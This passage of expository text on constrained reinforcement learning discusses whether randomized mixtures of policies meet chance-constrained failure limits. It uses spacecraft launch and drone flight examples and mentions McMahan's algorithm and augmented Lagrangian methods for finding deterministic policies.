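A mixed policy can be hard to defend if a task happens only once. Suppose a crewed spacecraft must launch with a failure probability of at most 10%, and a fair coin decides between policies A and C. The failure probability is within the limit before the toss, but if the coin selects A, the crew faces a 20% risk.

A defender of mixing policies can point out that every chance constraint averages over events that people may observe in advance. Suppose a deterministic policy never fails in calm weather and fails 20% of the time in wind, and half of all days are windy. Its overall failure probability is 10%, but on a windy morning the crew knows that the risk is 20%. If averaging over the weather is acceptable, averaging over a coin toss that selects the policy has the same mathematical justification.

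But although the operator can't change the wind, they can still replace A with C after the toss. Launching with A means knowingly using a policy that breaks the limit when a safe one is available. If that is unacceptable, the limit has to hold after the draw, so every policy in the mixture must be feasible on its own. Mixing then has no advantage, because the average return of feasible policies can't exceed the return of the best one. In the example with policies A, B and C, this stricter requirement lowers the optimum from 6 to 4.

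The defence is stronger for repeated tasks, provided the designer tosses the coin again before each episode. With a new toss before each of 1,000 drone flights, about 100 fail. If a single toss decides the policy for all 1,000, either about 200 fail or none do.

For a single run, the designer can look for the best deterministic policy instead. McMahan's algorithm does this for small problems with known transition probabilities. In larger problems, an augmented Lagrangian may find a good policy that the ordinary Lagrangian misses, but there is no guarantee that it is the best.
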